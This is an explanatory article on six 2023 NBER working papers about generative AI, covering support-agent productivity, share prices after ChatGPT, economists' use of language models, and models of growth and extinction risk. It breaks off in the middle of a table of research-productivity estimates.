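# NBER Working Papers on Generative AI in 2023

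## What are the 2023 NBER papers, and what prompted them?

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private, nonprofit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It is best known for its working papers, which are drafts that economists circulate for comment before a journal reviews them. In 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the NBER issued several working papers on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or code from patterns learned from data. Six of them, issued between February and November, cover topics ranging from the output of customer support workers to the survival of humanity.

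Two of the six papers use data. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) follows customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant, and *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) examines share prices after ChatGPT's release. *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023) is a practical guide for economists. The other three papers are theoretical. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of how AI could affect growth and wages. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how fast society should adopt a promising technology that might turn out to be harmful, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster growth against the chance of human extinction.

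| NBER number | Issued in 2023 | Paper | Question | Method | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30957 | February | Korinek | How can economists use language models in their own research? | Worked examples of 25 uses in six areas of research | *Journal of Economic Literature* 61(4), December 2023 |
| 31161 | April | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | What does an AI assistant do to workers' productivity? | Difference-in-differences: the change among agents with the tool against the change among agents still without it | *Quarterly Journal of Economics* 140(2), 2025 |
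| 31222 | May | Eisfeldt and colleagues | How did ChatGPT's release change the value of companies? | Scores for how much of each firm's work AI could speed up, set against its share returns | No journal version listed as of June 2026 |
| 31461 | July | Acemoglu and Lensman | How fast should an economy adopt a risky new technology, and can regulation help? | Mathematical model of adoption across many sectors, with learning about the risk | *American Economic Review: Insights* 6(3), September 2024 |
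| 31815 | October | Trammell and Korinek | What could AI do to growth, wages and the labour share? | Review that places many growth models in one framework | *Annual Review of Economics* 18(1), 2026 |
| 31837 | November | Jones | When is faster growth worth a risk of extinction? | Mathematical models of growth and existential risk | *American Economic Review: Insights* 6(4), December 2024 |

Korinek's guide was published in a journal under a new title, "Generative AI for Economic Research: Use Cases and Implications for Economists". The share-price study by Eisfeldt and colleagues is the only one of the six without a journal version in the table, and the RePEc catalogue of economics papers listed none in June 2026. *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) is a later version of that study, with Bledi Taska added as a fourth author.

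### How a working paper works

NBER working papers go back to 1973, and more than 1,200 now appear each year. Each carries a notice that it has not gone through peer review, the process in which other specialists judge a paper before a journal accepts it. The NBER's board of directors, which reviews the organisation's official publications, does not review working papers either. According to NBER's *Working Papers*, their purpose is "to encourage discussion and suggestions for revision before publication". An economist and NBER fellow who writes as paulgp says that only the NBER's research associates and faculty research fellows, whom it selects, may post papers.

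NBER does not allow working papers to recommend policies, but they may analyze what policies would do. Theorists writing about regulation or extinction can follow this rule by deriving what would be best under stated assumptions and leaving readers to decide whether those assumptions are realistic.

Economists tolerate unreviewed drafts because journals are slow. Korinek's guide took about ten months to go from the NBER to a journal, which is quick. The support-agent study took about two years, and the growth review did not appear in its journal until 2026. Generative AI changes from month to month, so a paper released only after peer review would describe systems that nobody used any more.

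Economists can respond quickly to major events, but their response time varies widely. The Philadelphia Fed's *Words of economics* tracks phrases in about 281,000 economics papers since 1985 and compares them with the *New York Times*. Mentions of the global financial crisis peaked in the newspaper in the second quarter of 2010 and in the research two and a half years later. For the COVID crisis, the gap was only two quarters. The sample mixes drafts with journal articles, so it does not isolate what the drafts contributed.

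Quick release makes these papers harder to cite precisely, because an NBER paper keeps its number when its text is revised. Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised theirs in November 2023, seven months after it was first issued, and Trammell and Korinek revised theirs in September 2025. A figure or claim attributed to "the NBER paper" may come from either version.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

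On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and carries out requests typed in ordinary language. The release was useful to Eisfeldt and colleagues because it gave a large technological shock a known date, so researchers could compare prices before and after it. They were still writing when news came that IBM was halting hiring for 7,800 jobs that AI might replace, and they noted it in a footnote to their May draft.

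Korinek's guide came out in February 2023, before that spring's warnings about AI. On 14 March OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. According to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, more than 1,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

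Acemoglu and Lensman issued their paper in July, and its first two footnotes link to *New York Times* coverage of the extinction warning and to the pause letter. The letter called for a delay but left aside whether one would be worthwhile, which is the question the paper addresses. Slower adoption means giving up output in the meantime, but it allows time to find out where the dangers lie. Although Acemoglu had signed the letter, he and Lensman treat it as an open question in their introduction whether slowing down a promising technology "would ever make sense", and note that economists had done little work on the matter. The press connected the paper to the same fears. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* discussed it alongside a 2022 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential disaster was 10%.

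Jones was working on a related problem. In a draft dated 12 September and marked "Version 0.7", Jones refers to warnings from leading researchers at OpenAI and Google and asks under what conditions AI research should continue or stop. Acemoglu and Lensman had already described an earlier version of Jones's model in their July paper, which Jones cites in the September draft. They were reading each other's drafts months before the NBER gave Jones's paper a number.

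None of this establishes how many papers about generative AI there were. According to paulgp, the NBER series as a whole grew by about 5% a year between 2022 and 2024, so AI did not bring a large increase in papers overall. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) found that the share of papers whose authors disclose using AI rose from zero in 2022 to about one in six in 2026, across 23 institutional series. But this measures the use of AI as a tool, not research about AI. An economist may use a chatbot to write code for a paper on pensions, or study AI without using it.

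### Work that began before ChatGPT

The support-agent study covers events that began before ChatGPT's release, though the paper looks like a response to ChatGPT and its timing certainly helped it find readers. The software firm tried the assistant in a seven-week pilot with 50 agents and then extended it gradually, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. Most of the agents who would get the assistant had therefore been using it for well over a year when ChatGPT was released. The assistant ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT family, which later produced ChatGPT, with further training on customer service conversations.

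The growth review was written even earlier. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) first appeared in October 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Its subtitle describes it as "a guide to the vast range of possibilities". Trammell and Korinek wanted to explain to economists what worries "singularitarians", people who expect AI to set off extremely rapid growth, and to teach singularitarians the economists' tools. A text dated February 2023 still bears the institute's 2020 number, and the NBER version followed in October 2023. ChatGPT came out after the review first appeared, and it increased the number of people who wanted to read about the subject.

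Jones was also returning to an earlier theme. In a 2016 paper, he had considered whether richer societies should slow growth, or redirect it towards life-saving technology, when new inventions can also kill. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, cite NBER working papers on AI and productivity from as far back as November 2017. Only the study of share prices could not have existed without ChatGPT, because it measures the effect of ChatGPT's release.

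### Contact with researchers on AI risk

Title pages and acknowledgements suggest whom these economists were talking to. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* has the closest tie to research on AI risk. Philip Trammell worked at the Global Priorities Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how society should manage advanced AI, lists the paper among its research. Trammell and Korinek also had ties to mainstream institutions. They did part of the work while Trammell was a visiting fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Korinek was one at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Erik Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford, the same one Trammell visited, funded the support-agent study.

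Jones, at Stanford's business school, thanks Trammell, Korinek and Tom Davidson for comments. Davidson was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the paper cites his 2021 work on explosive growth. It also cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the earliest writers on the danger from AI, and a 2023 overview by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann of the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system goals that match human ones.

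Acemoglu and Lensman, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thank only economists: Glen Weyl, Joshua Gans and Jones. But they also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of growth and existential risk, and cite Toby Shevlane and colleagues on how capable AI systems could do harm. The two data papers have much weaker links to research on AI risk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank mostly economists and people from the technology industry, while Eisfeldt and colleagues acknowledge funding from two centres at the University of California, Los Angeles. Thanking someone for help is not evidence that they agreed with the result, or that the economists adopted anyone's estimate of the danger.

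### Ideas the papers share

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text from what came before. Developers can then train it further on examples from one line of work, such as customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that this matters to economists because ordinary software needs a programmer to spell out each rule, and people cannot fully explain how they do much of their work. A language model asked to write an email refusing someone a raise will probably produce something tactful, though no programmer defined tact, because its training text included many such refusals. The same method can also produce false statements in fluent prose, a familiar failing of the 2023 systems.

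Economists estimate which jobs such a program might affect by treating each job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over or speed up. Eisfeldt and colleagues use O*NET, a US database that describes each occupation with about 22 task statements, for a total of 19,265 task-occupation pairs. They count a task as exposed to generative AI if the technology could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. This measure does not distinguish between workers the technology would help and workers it would replace. Trammell and Korinek apply the same idea to a whole economy, using models in which output depends on many tasks and machines become able to perform more of them.

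The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, or *wL/Y*, where *w* is the wage, *L* the number of workers and *Y* total output. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. Trammell and Korinek put capital's share at roughly a third in developed countries over the long run, which leaves about two thirds for labour. The labour share can fall while workers get richer. If output rises by 50% and wages by 10%, while the number of workers stays the same, the labour share drops from 67% to about 49%.

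Both risk models use a discount rate, ρ, to compare gains and losses at different dates. A benefit that arrives *t* years from now counts *e*<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> times as much as the same benefit today. At a rate of 5% a year, a benefit 20 years away counts about 37% as much, and a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth 1/ρ, or 20, times one year's benefit. If the benefit grows at a rate *g*, the total is 1/(ρ − *g*) times the first year's benefit, so growth of 3% raises the multiple from 20 to 50. The total approaches infinity as *g* approaches ρ, so Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the discount rate is higher than the new technology's growth rate.

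The last shared idea is the social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy and chooses whatever maximizes overall welfare. Economists use the planner's choices as a standard for judging what real firms do, since a firm counts its own profits and may ignore harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. Their planner adds up output minus damage, discounted over time, and values each extra unit of output equally. Jones instead adds up people's wellbeing, which an extra dollar raises less for someone who is already rich.

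## What did generative AI do for workers and for company values?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied technical support agents who answer questions by chat for a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents work in the Philippines. A typical chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong. New agents take months to get good at this. About 60% of agents across the industry leave each year, so employers are always training beginners.

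The AI assistant monitored each chat and showed the agent suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had fine-tuned a GPT model on past chats labelled with how long they took and whether the agent solved the problem. They also flagged the chats of agents whom the company rated as top performers, so that the model would learn those agents' habits. Customers saw only what the agent chose to send. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

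### Measuring the gain

The company could not give everyone the assistant at once because each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, only two people ran the sessions, and the company had capped its spending on the tool. In October 2020 about 5% of the agents in an average team had access, and by January 2021 about 70% did. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had started using the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it.

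Difference-in-differences compares the change in output among agents who got the tool with the change among those still waiting for it. Comparing only output before and after adoption would mislead, because tax season and other changes affect everyone's output. Comparing only users with non-users would also mislead, because the agents who later got the tool were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. Suppose an agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 issues an hour after getting the tool, while colleagues who are still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 issues an hour. The method assumes that, without the tool, both groups would have improved by the same amount.

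With thousands of agents and many starting dates, the researchers make the comparison with a regression:

*y*<sub>it</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *β*AI<sub>it</sub> + *γX*<sub>it</sub> + *ε*<sub>it</sub>

Here *y*<sub>it</sub> is the number of issues agent *i* resolves per hour in month *t*. The term *α*<sub>i</sub> captures lasting differences between agents, *δ*<sub>t</sub> captures whatever affects everyone in a given month, *X*<sub>it</sub> is the agent's time in the job, and *ε*<sub>it</sub> is unexplained variation. AI<sub>it</sub> equals 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, so *β* is the gain from the tool. With controls only for month and location, *β* is 0.47. Adding controls for individual agents and experience reduces it to 0.30. The average before adoption was 1.97, so the gain is 0.30/1.97, or 15%.

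| Measure | Average before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (about 15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80% | −0.12 points, no meaningful change |

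Chats per hour rose more than shorter chats alone would explain, which suggests that agents also handled more chats at once.

### Why beginners gained most

The gains varied widely by skill and experience. Output rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents but did not rise among the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it and may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better.

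New agents with the assistant also improved faster. All new agents started at about 1.8 resolutions an hour. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

Software outages provided decent evidence that agents were learning from the suggestions rather than just copying them. During outages, agents who had used the software for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before adoption, while those who had used it for only one month were hardly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The evidence is imprecise because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether agents solved the problem.

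The tool's effect also depended on how common the problem was. It shortened chats about the most common topics by roughly 10%, moderately rare ones by 14%, and the rarest by 11%. It helped most with moderately rare problems because agents already knew how to handle common ones, such as resetting a password, and the model had been trained on few examples of the rarest.

The main result barely changed between versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' November 2023 revision of the NBER draft put the average productivity gain at 14% among 5,179 agents, and at 34% for novice and low-skilled workers. The November 2024 version, whose main figures the journal kept, put the average at 15% among 5,172 agents, and at about 30% for those workers. The claim about learning became firmer; the 2023 abstract had said only that the assistant "may lead to worker learning".

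### How reliable is the 15%?

Managers decided which agents got training and when, so they could have put forward people who were about to improve anyway. To check this, the researchers predicted when each agent would get the tool from the date anyone on that agent's team first got it. A manager's view of one agent should affect the team's date less than the agent's own. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 resolutions an hour, so there is no sign that favouritism inflated the main result, but the large difference between the estimates leaves the exact size of the gain uncertain.

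In the pilot, the company randomly assigned about 50 agents to get the tool or go without, but the researchers had no record of who was in the comparison group. They could identify only the 22 agents who got the tool, so they compared them with other colleagues who did not yet have it. The gain was similar to the main estimate, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would have provided.

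All of this evidence comes from one firm and its contractors, doing work that suits a language model unusually well. AI does not always help weaker workers. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes an experiment in which less skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with an AI assistant than without one. They tended to follow generic advice that did not fit their businesses. The support agents' model was trained on their own company's successful chats, which may be why following its advice helped them.

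Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on wages or on how many people the firm hired. If agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, the same number of issues takes about 13% fewer hours. The researchers could not tell whether the firm answered more questions or employed fewer people as a result.

### Entry-level jobs since 2023

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study hiring across the US economy using records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers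 show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because of layoffs. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the paper led with 13% and then 16%, but those figures were calculated differently, adjusting for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%.

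Customer service is one of the occupations where young people's employment has fallen, according to SIEPR. This need not contradict the support-agent study, in which beginners gained most, because a tool can make each beginner more productive and still reduce the number of beginners a firm wants. The studies also cover different groups. Novices in the support-agent study were new to the job and usually in the Philippines, while the payroll study counts young people in the United States.

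The explanations are harder to reconcile. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggests that AI replaces the knowledge in textbooks and written procedures, which young workers bring from their education, but not the unwritten know-how of experienced workers. The support-agent study suggested that a language model can learn such know-how from the chats of top performers. Both could be true if AI has so far learned the know-how of some jobs and not others, but neither study tests this.

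Whether AI caused the fall in hiring is still in dispute. SIEPR points out that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and that two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations fell between then and ChatGPT's release. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive, because they learn less when they are not beside their colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August data support this, showing a gap of about 18 percentage points in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, both before and after controlling for sensitivity to interest rates.

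Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. A weak job market for graduates in general could produce this result, and so could AI if it mainly affects the work graduates do. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

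Wider evidence shows little change in employment so far. According to SIEPR, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. A large Danish study found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. In mid-2026 the US Census Bureau's survey found that about 20% of firms used AI, and a household survey found that more than 40% of workers did. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it.

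### Scoring a company's exposure

When workers produce more, the benefit can go to them as pay, to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit. The support-agent study could not distinguish between these outcomes. Share prices offer some evidence of the owners' gains because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn.

To work out which companies generative AI was likely to affect, Eisfeldt and colleagues first gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a written scoring guide and asked it to apply the halved-time test to every O*NET task. A task scores 1 if it already passes the test with ChatGPT alone, 0.5 if it would pass only with extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. For example, adjusting a telemarketer's sales script scores 1, and connecting heating equipment scores 0. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5.

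An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. If four of an occupation's 20 tasks score 1, six score 0.5 and the rest score 0, its exposure is (4 + 3)/20, or 35%. The researchers then calculated each firm's exposure by averaging across its occupations, weighted by the number of employees in each, using job titles from LinkedIn and other online profiles. If 60% of a firm's staff work in an occupation with 50% exposure and the rest in one with 10% exposure, the firm's exposure is 34%.

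They did this for 2,518 listed companies. Among the largest, IBM and Intuit scored near the top, while Starbucks, Walmart and UPS scored near the bottom. But the differences are modest, with four-fifths of the firms between 27% and 44%.

GPT-3.5 judged what language models can do by applying a guide that people had written, much as a research assistant would. On a sample of 100 tasks, three separate runs agreed at least 88% of the time. The scores also matched what companies were telling investors. After ChatGPT's release, a firm with exposure 10 points higher was 7.6 points more likely to mention generative AI when discussing its results with them.

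Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in who uses generative AI, but far from all of it. *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), the Atlanta Fed's transcript of a conference session where Schubert spoke, gives stronger support for the firm scores. It reports that by the end of 2024, highly exposed companies were much more likely to advertise jobs that mentioned generative AI skills. Companies that already had many technically skilled workers were better at turning exposure into use.

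### Share prices after ChatGPT

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted the companies into fifths by exposure and tracked a hypothetical portfolio they called "Artificial Minus Human", which bought the most exposed fifth and shorted the least exposed fifth (bet that their shares would fall). Market-wide rises and falls largely cancel out, so the return measures how the two groups performed relative to each other, not whether ChatGPT raised the value of the stock market as a whole.

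From 30 November to 14 December 2022, the portfolio gained about 0.4% a day. On other days in the sample, which ran to the end of March 2023, the gain was close to zero. In a March 2024 revision, Eisfeldt and colleagues put the daily gain at 0.44%, or nearly 5% over the 11 trading days. The result was almost the same when they compared firms only within the same industry, so a rise in technology shares alone does not explain it. When the 2023 draft adjusted for five standard influences on share returns, the gain fell to about 0.3% a day.

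The researchers chose this two-week window partly because exposed firms' shares had moved unusually sharply in it. They looked at the size of the movements and ignored their direction, so the choice may have made the gap look larger, but it would not by itself have favoured the exposed firms. A more basic problem is that the study relies on one event, so any other news in those two weeks that was good for companies with many office workers would also count as an effect of ChatGPT.

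Results differed widely by industry. Publishing, a category that includes Microsoft and Salesforce, did well. Finance fell overall, but its more exposed firms beat the less exposed ones by a wide margin. In real estate, the more exposed firms did worse than their rivals, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to use AI against them. Construction and mining showed no clear difference, which is unsurprising because most of the work is physical.

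### Replacing workers or helping them

A company can profit from AI by employing fewer people or by getting more from the people it has. In the 2023 draft, Eisfeldt and colleagues wrote that they "do not take a stand" on which effect investors had in mind. In the 2024 revision, they favored the view that investors expected AI to replace workers.

The new evidence depends on a distinction between core tasks, which define a job, and supplemental ones. If AI can do a proofreader's core tasks, the employer may not need the proofreader, but a financial manager who gets help with supplemental tasks has more time for the core ones. After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements fell by 8% and hourly wages by 0.6% for each standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between occupations) of exposure to AI. The effect on advertisements was 66% larger where all the exposure came from core tasks.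 Exposed firms also reported higher profits, and the link between exposure and share returns was stronger for core tasks. The authors conclude that owners gained more than workers, which would tend to push the labour share down.

Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, raised two objections. The first is that the scoring may have predetermined the result, because tasks that pass the halved-time test may be the ones where AI is most likely to replace people.

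Dessaint's second objection comes from the paper's own estimates. The estimated effect of exposure on firm value is 0.380 for a firm whose exposed tasks are all core, and 0.380 − 1.937, or about −1.56, for one whose exposed tasks are all supplemental. Taken literally, these estimates mean that a company loses value when AI helps its workers without replacing them, which Dessaint found hard to understand. The second case is extreme and may describe few real firms, but the test still separates replacement from assistance less cleanly than the revision suggests. The falls in job advertisements are better evidence for replacement than the share prices are.

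### Did the gains last?

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Paul Whelan, in a 2025 conference discussion of Eisfeldt and colleagues' paper, asked whether the shock was permanent or temporary. Whelan also noted that a share price can rise when investors expect larger profits or when they value the same future profits more highly, for instance because they see less risk, and recommended looking at more events and at analysts' profit forecasts. The paper's 2024 revision had already found that analysts raised their forecasts for exposed firms, which supports the explanation that investors expected larger profits.

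The early gains had not disappeared by the end of March 2023, when the portfolio was up 9.4%, or 5.1% when comparing firms within the same industry. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed conference that the portfolio had risen again when OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, a small step towards meeting Whelan's request for more events.

The 2024 revision found larger gains for exposed companies with plenty of their own data, and its explanation was that AI would make the data more valuable. But at the same conference, the moderator, Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech, noted that such companies were among those hit in February and March 2026, when new tools from Anthropic and OpenAI began to compete with their software.

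Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, provide the most extensive later evidence on AI and share returns. They measured weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models. A company counts as exposed if its share price tends to rise when AI use grows quickly. Shares in the most exposed fifth of companies later returned about 0.6% a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth. The difference was about 0.34% a week when the researchers left out weeks in which leading developers released new models.

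The later returns show that investors kept rewarding some kind of connection to AI, but they do not trace what happened to the companies that gained in 2022. Borri and colleagues infer exposure from share prices, while Eisfeldt and colleagues infer it from what employees do, and the two approaches give very different rankings. Existing task-based scores explain less than 2% of the variation in the market-based scores across occupations. Analytical work ranks high in exposure for Eisfeldt and colleagues but tends to rank low for Borri and colleagues. The later returns therefore do not establish whether investors were right about the companies they favoured in December 2022.

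## How much could automating research and production speed up growth?

The 15% gain among support agents was a one-off improvement in an existing job. For growth to stay higher year after year, AI would have to produce gains that compound, such as by speeding up research or letting machines build more machines. Of the six NBER papers, only Korinek's guide tested how well language models could do the work of a researcher.

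### An economist tries out the models

In February 2023 Korinek worked through 25 research tasks in six areas: developing ideas, writing, background research, coding, data analysis and mathematics. Most of the examples used an OpenAI model slightly more capable than the original ChatGPT. He rated each task from 1 (experimental, with inconsistent results) to 3 (highly useful). He gave 13 tasks a 3, nine a 2 and three a 1.

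Brainstorming got a 3. When asked how AI might increase inequality, the model listed ten ways. Korinek found them reasonable but unoriginal, and repetitive after the fifth. Writing code got a 2, because the model could plot a graph but gave inconsistent answers to basic economic problems, such as how a monopolist should set its price. Deriving equations got a 1. In one test, the model set up a consumer's spending problem but got a derivative wrong and then produced mostly gibberish. It solved the rest after Korinek corrected the derivative.

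The model also failed on textbook material. Korinek asked for the second theorem of welfare economics, and the model gave him the first, which holds that competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. When he objected, its reply defended the answer and swapped the two theorems.

Korinek would not have hired a human assistant who made such mistakes so confidently. He still found the model useful for "micro tasks", which are too small to hand to another person, because it answered within seconds and he could check the result himself.

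The ratings are one expert's opinion, based on demonstrations, and Korinek did not measure how much time the models saved or whether they improved anyone's research. The journal version, *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023), cites experiments in which ChatGPT made writers 40% faster and a coding assistant made programmers 56% faster. Both experiments looked at single tasks, which are only part of research. In this September 2023 version, Korinek also expanded the list from 25 uses to "dozens", added drawing figures from data, and promised regular updates online.

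Korinek expected language models to make researchers more productive right away. Later the models would write more and more of each paper, while people posed the questions and judged the answers. Eventually AI systems might build better economic models than people could, and economists' work might become redundant. He called this last step speculative but was "quite confident" about the earlier ones. He was a little more cautious in the journal version, writing only that "we cannot rule out" AI producing superior research by itself.

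The low ratings for mathematics are now badly out of date, since AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. But faster thinking adds little to growth if experiments still take as long as before.

### When machines can build more machines

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy's output with the equation

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *BL*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* measure how productive technology makes each of them. Today capital and labour mostly need each other. A warehouse that buys more and more forklifts without hiring drivers soon gains nothing, so capital alone cannot keep output growing. Rich countries have grown by making each worker more productive, which raises *B* by about 2% a year.

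Suppose instead that machines could do everything workers do. Output would then be

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

and the economy could grow simply by building machines, some of which would build more machines. If machines start by producing 40 units and workers 60, and the machines' output doubles every two years, then after ten years machines produce 1,280 units and workers still produce 60. The labour share has fallen from 60% to under 5%, although workers produce and earn as much as before. Growth would accelerate if the machines also improved, because *A* is in effect the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

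A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run short. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If resources keep a fixed share of income, output grows at the rate

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = *g*<sub>A</sub>/(1 − *α*)

where *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of technology and *α* is capital's share of income. With technology improving by 1% a year, a capital share of one third gives growth of 1.5%. If automation raised capital's share to 95% and left 5% for resources, growth would be 20%. The result depends on resources keeping a small share. If they became harder to replace as machines multiplied, output would end up waiting for them, as it now waits for workers.

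This could eventually happen even if machines do not become much better. If a robot that can do any job is possible at some price, rising wages will one day make it worth buying. But Trammell and Korinek found no sign of this in economic data up to 2025. Growth was not speeding up, and production still needed both capital and labour.

### Why wages could go either way

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Automation raises output but lowers the labour share. If output grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages rise by two thirds, but if the share falls to 5%, they drop by a sixth.

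Wages rise quickly if people remain even slightly different from machines, because abundant machines make whatever people do best more valuable. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding more of them doesn't change wages. Wages can also fall, for example when machines and people compete for scarce land, or when owners move their money from equipment that people use into robots that replace workers.

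Trammell and Korinek work out the last case. Wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves fast enough to make up for the lost equipment:

*g*<sub>B</sub> > *α*/(1 − *α*) × *g*<sub>A</sub>

Here *α* is capital's share in the part of the economy that still employs people, and *g*<sub>A</sub> is how fast robots improve. If *α* is one third and robots improve by 10% a year, the technology that helps workers must improve by more than 5% a year.

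Demand for human work could persist even if machines can do all of it. People still spend money on horses and sailboats, though motors have replaced them for most purposes. Trammell and Korinek write that customers may prefer people to provide childcare, sport and religious services, but conclude that economic theory cannot predict how much this work would pay.

### When research speeds up research

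For research, Trammell and Korinek start with a standard equation for the growth rate of technology:

*g*<sub>A</sub> ∝ *A*<sup>−β</sup>*L*<sup>λ</sup>

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

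If machines do the research, capital *K* replaces *L*. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more capital, so with a fixed number of workers *K* grows in step with *A*. Substituting *A* for *K* gives

*g*<sub>A</sub> ∝ *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Advances in technology therefore help produce further advances, but growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and technology doubles. Research input also doubles, but ideas become eight (2<sup>3</sup>) times harder to find, so technology grows at a quarter of its earlier rate. If β were only 0.2, ideas would become about 15% harder to find and technology would grow 74% faster than before.

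Economists have mostly estimated the ratio λ/β, because the two are hard to measure separately. Bloom and colleagues put the ratio at about 1/3. Ekerdt and Wu argue that average ability falls as more people become researchers, which makes research look less productive than it is. After correcting for this, they get about 3/5. Average ability would not fall if the added researchers were copies of the best AI model.

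| Estimate cited by Trammell and Korinek | λ/β | Growth rate after technology doubles, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | about 1/3 | 25% of the earlier rate |
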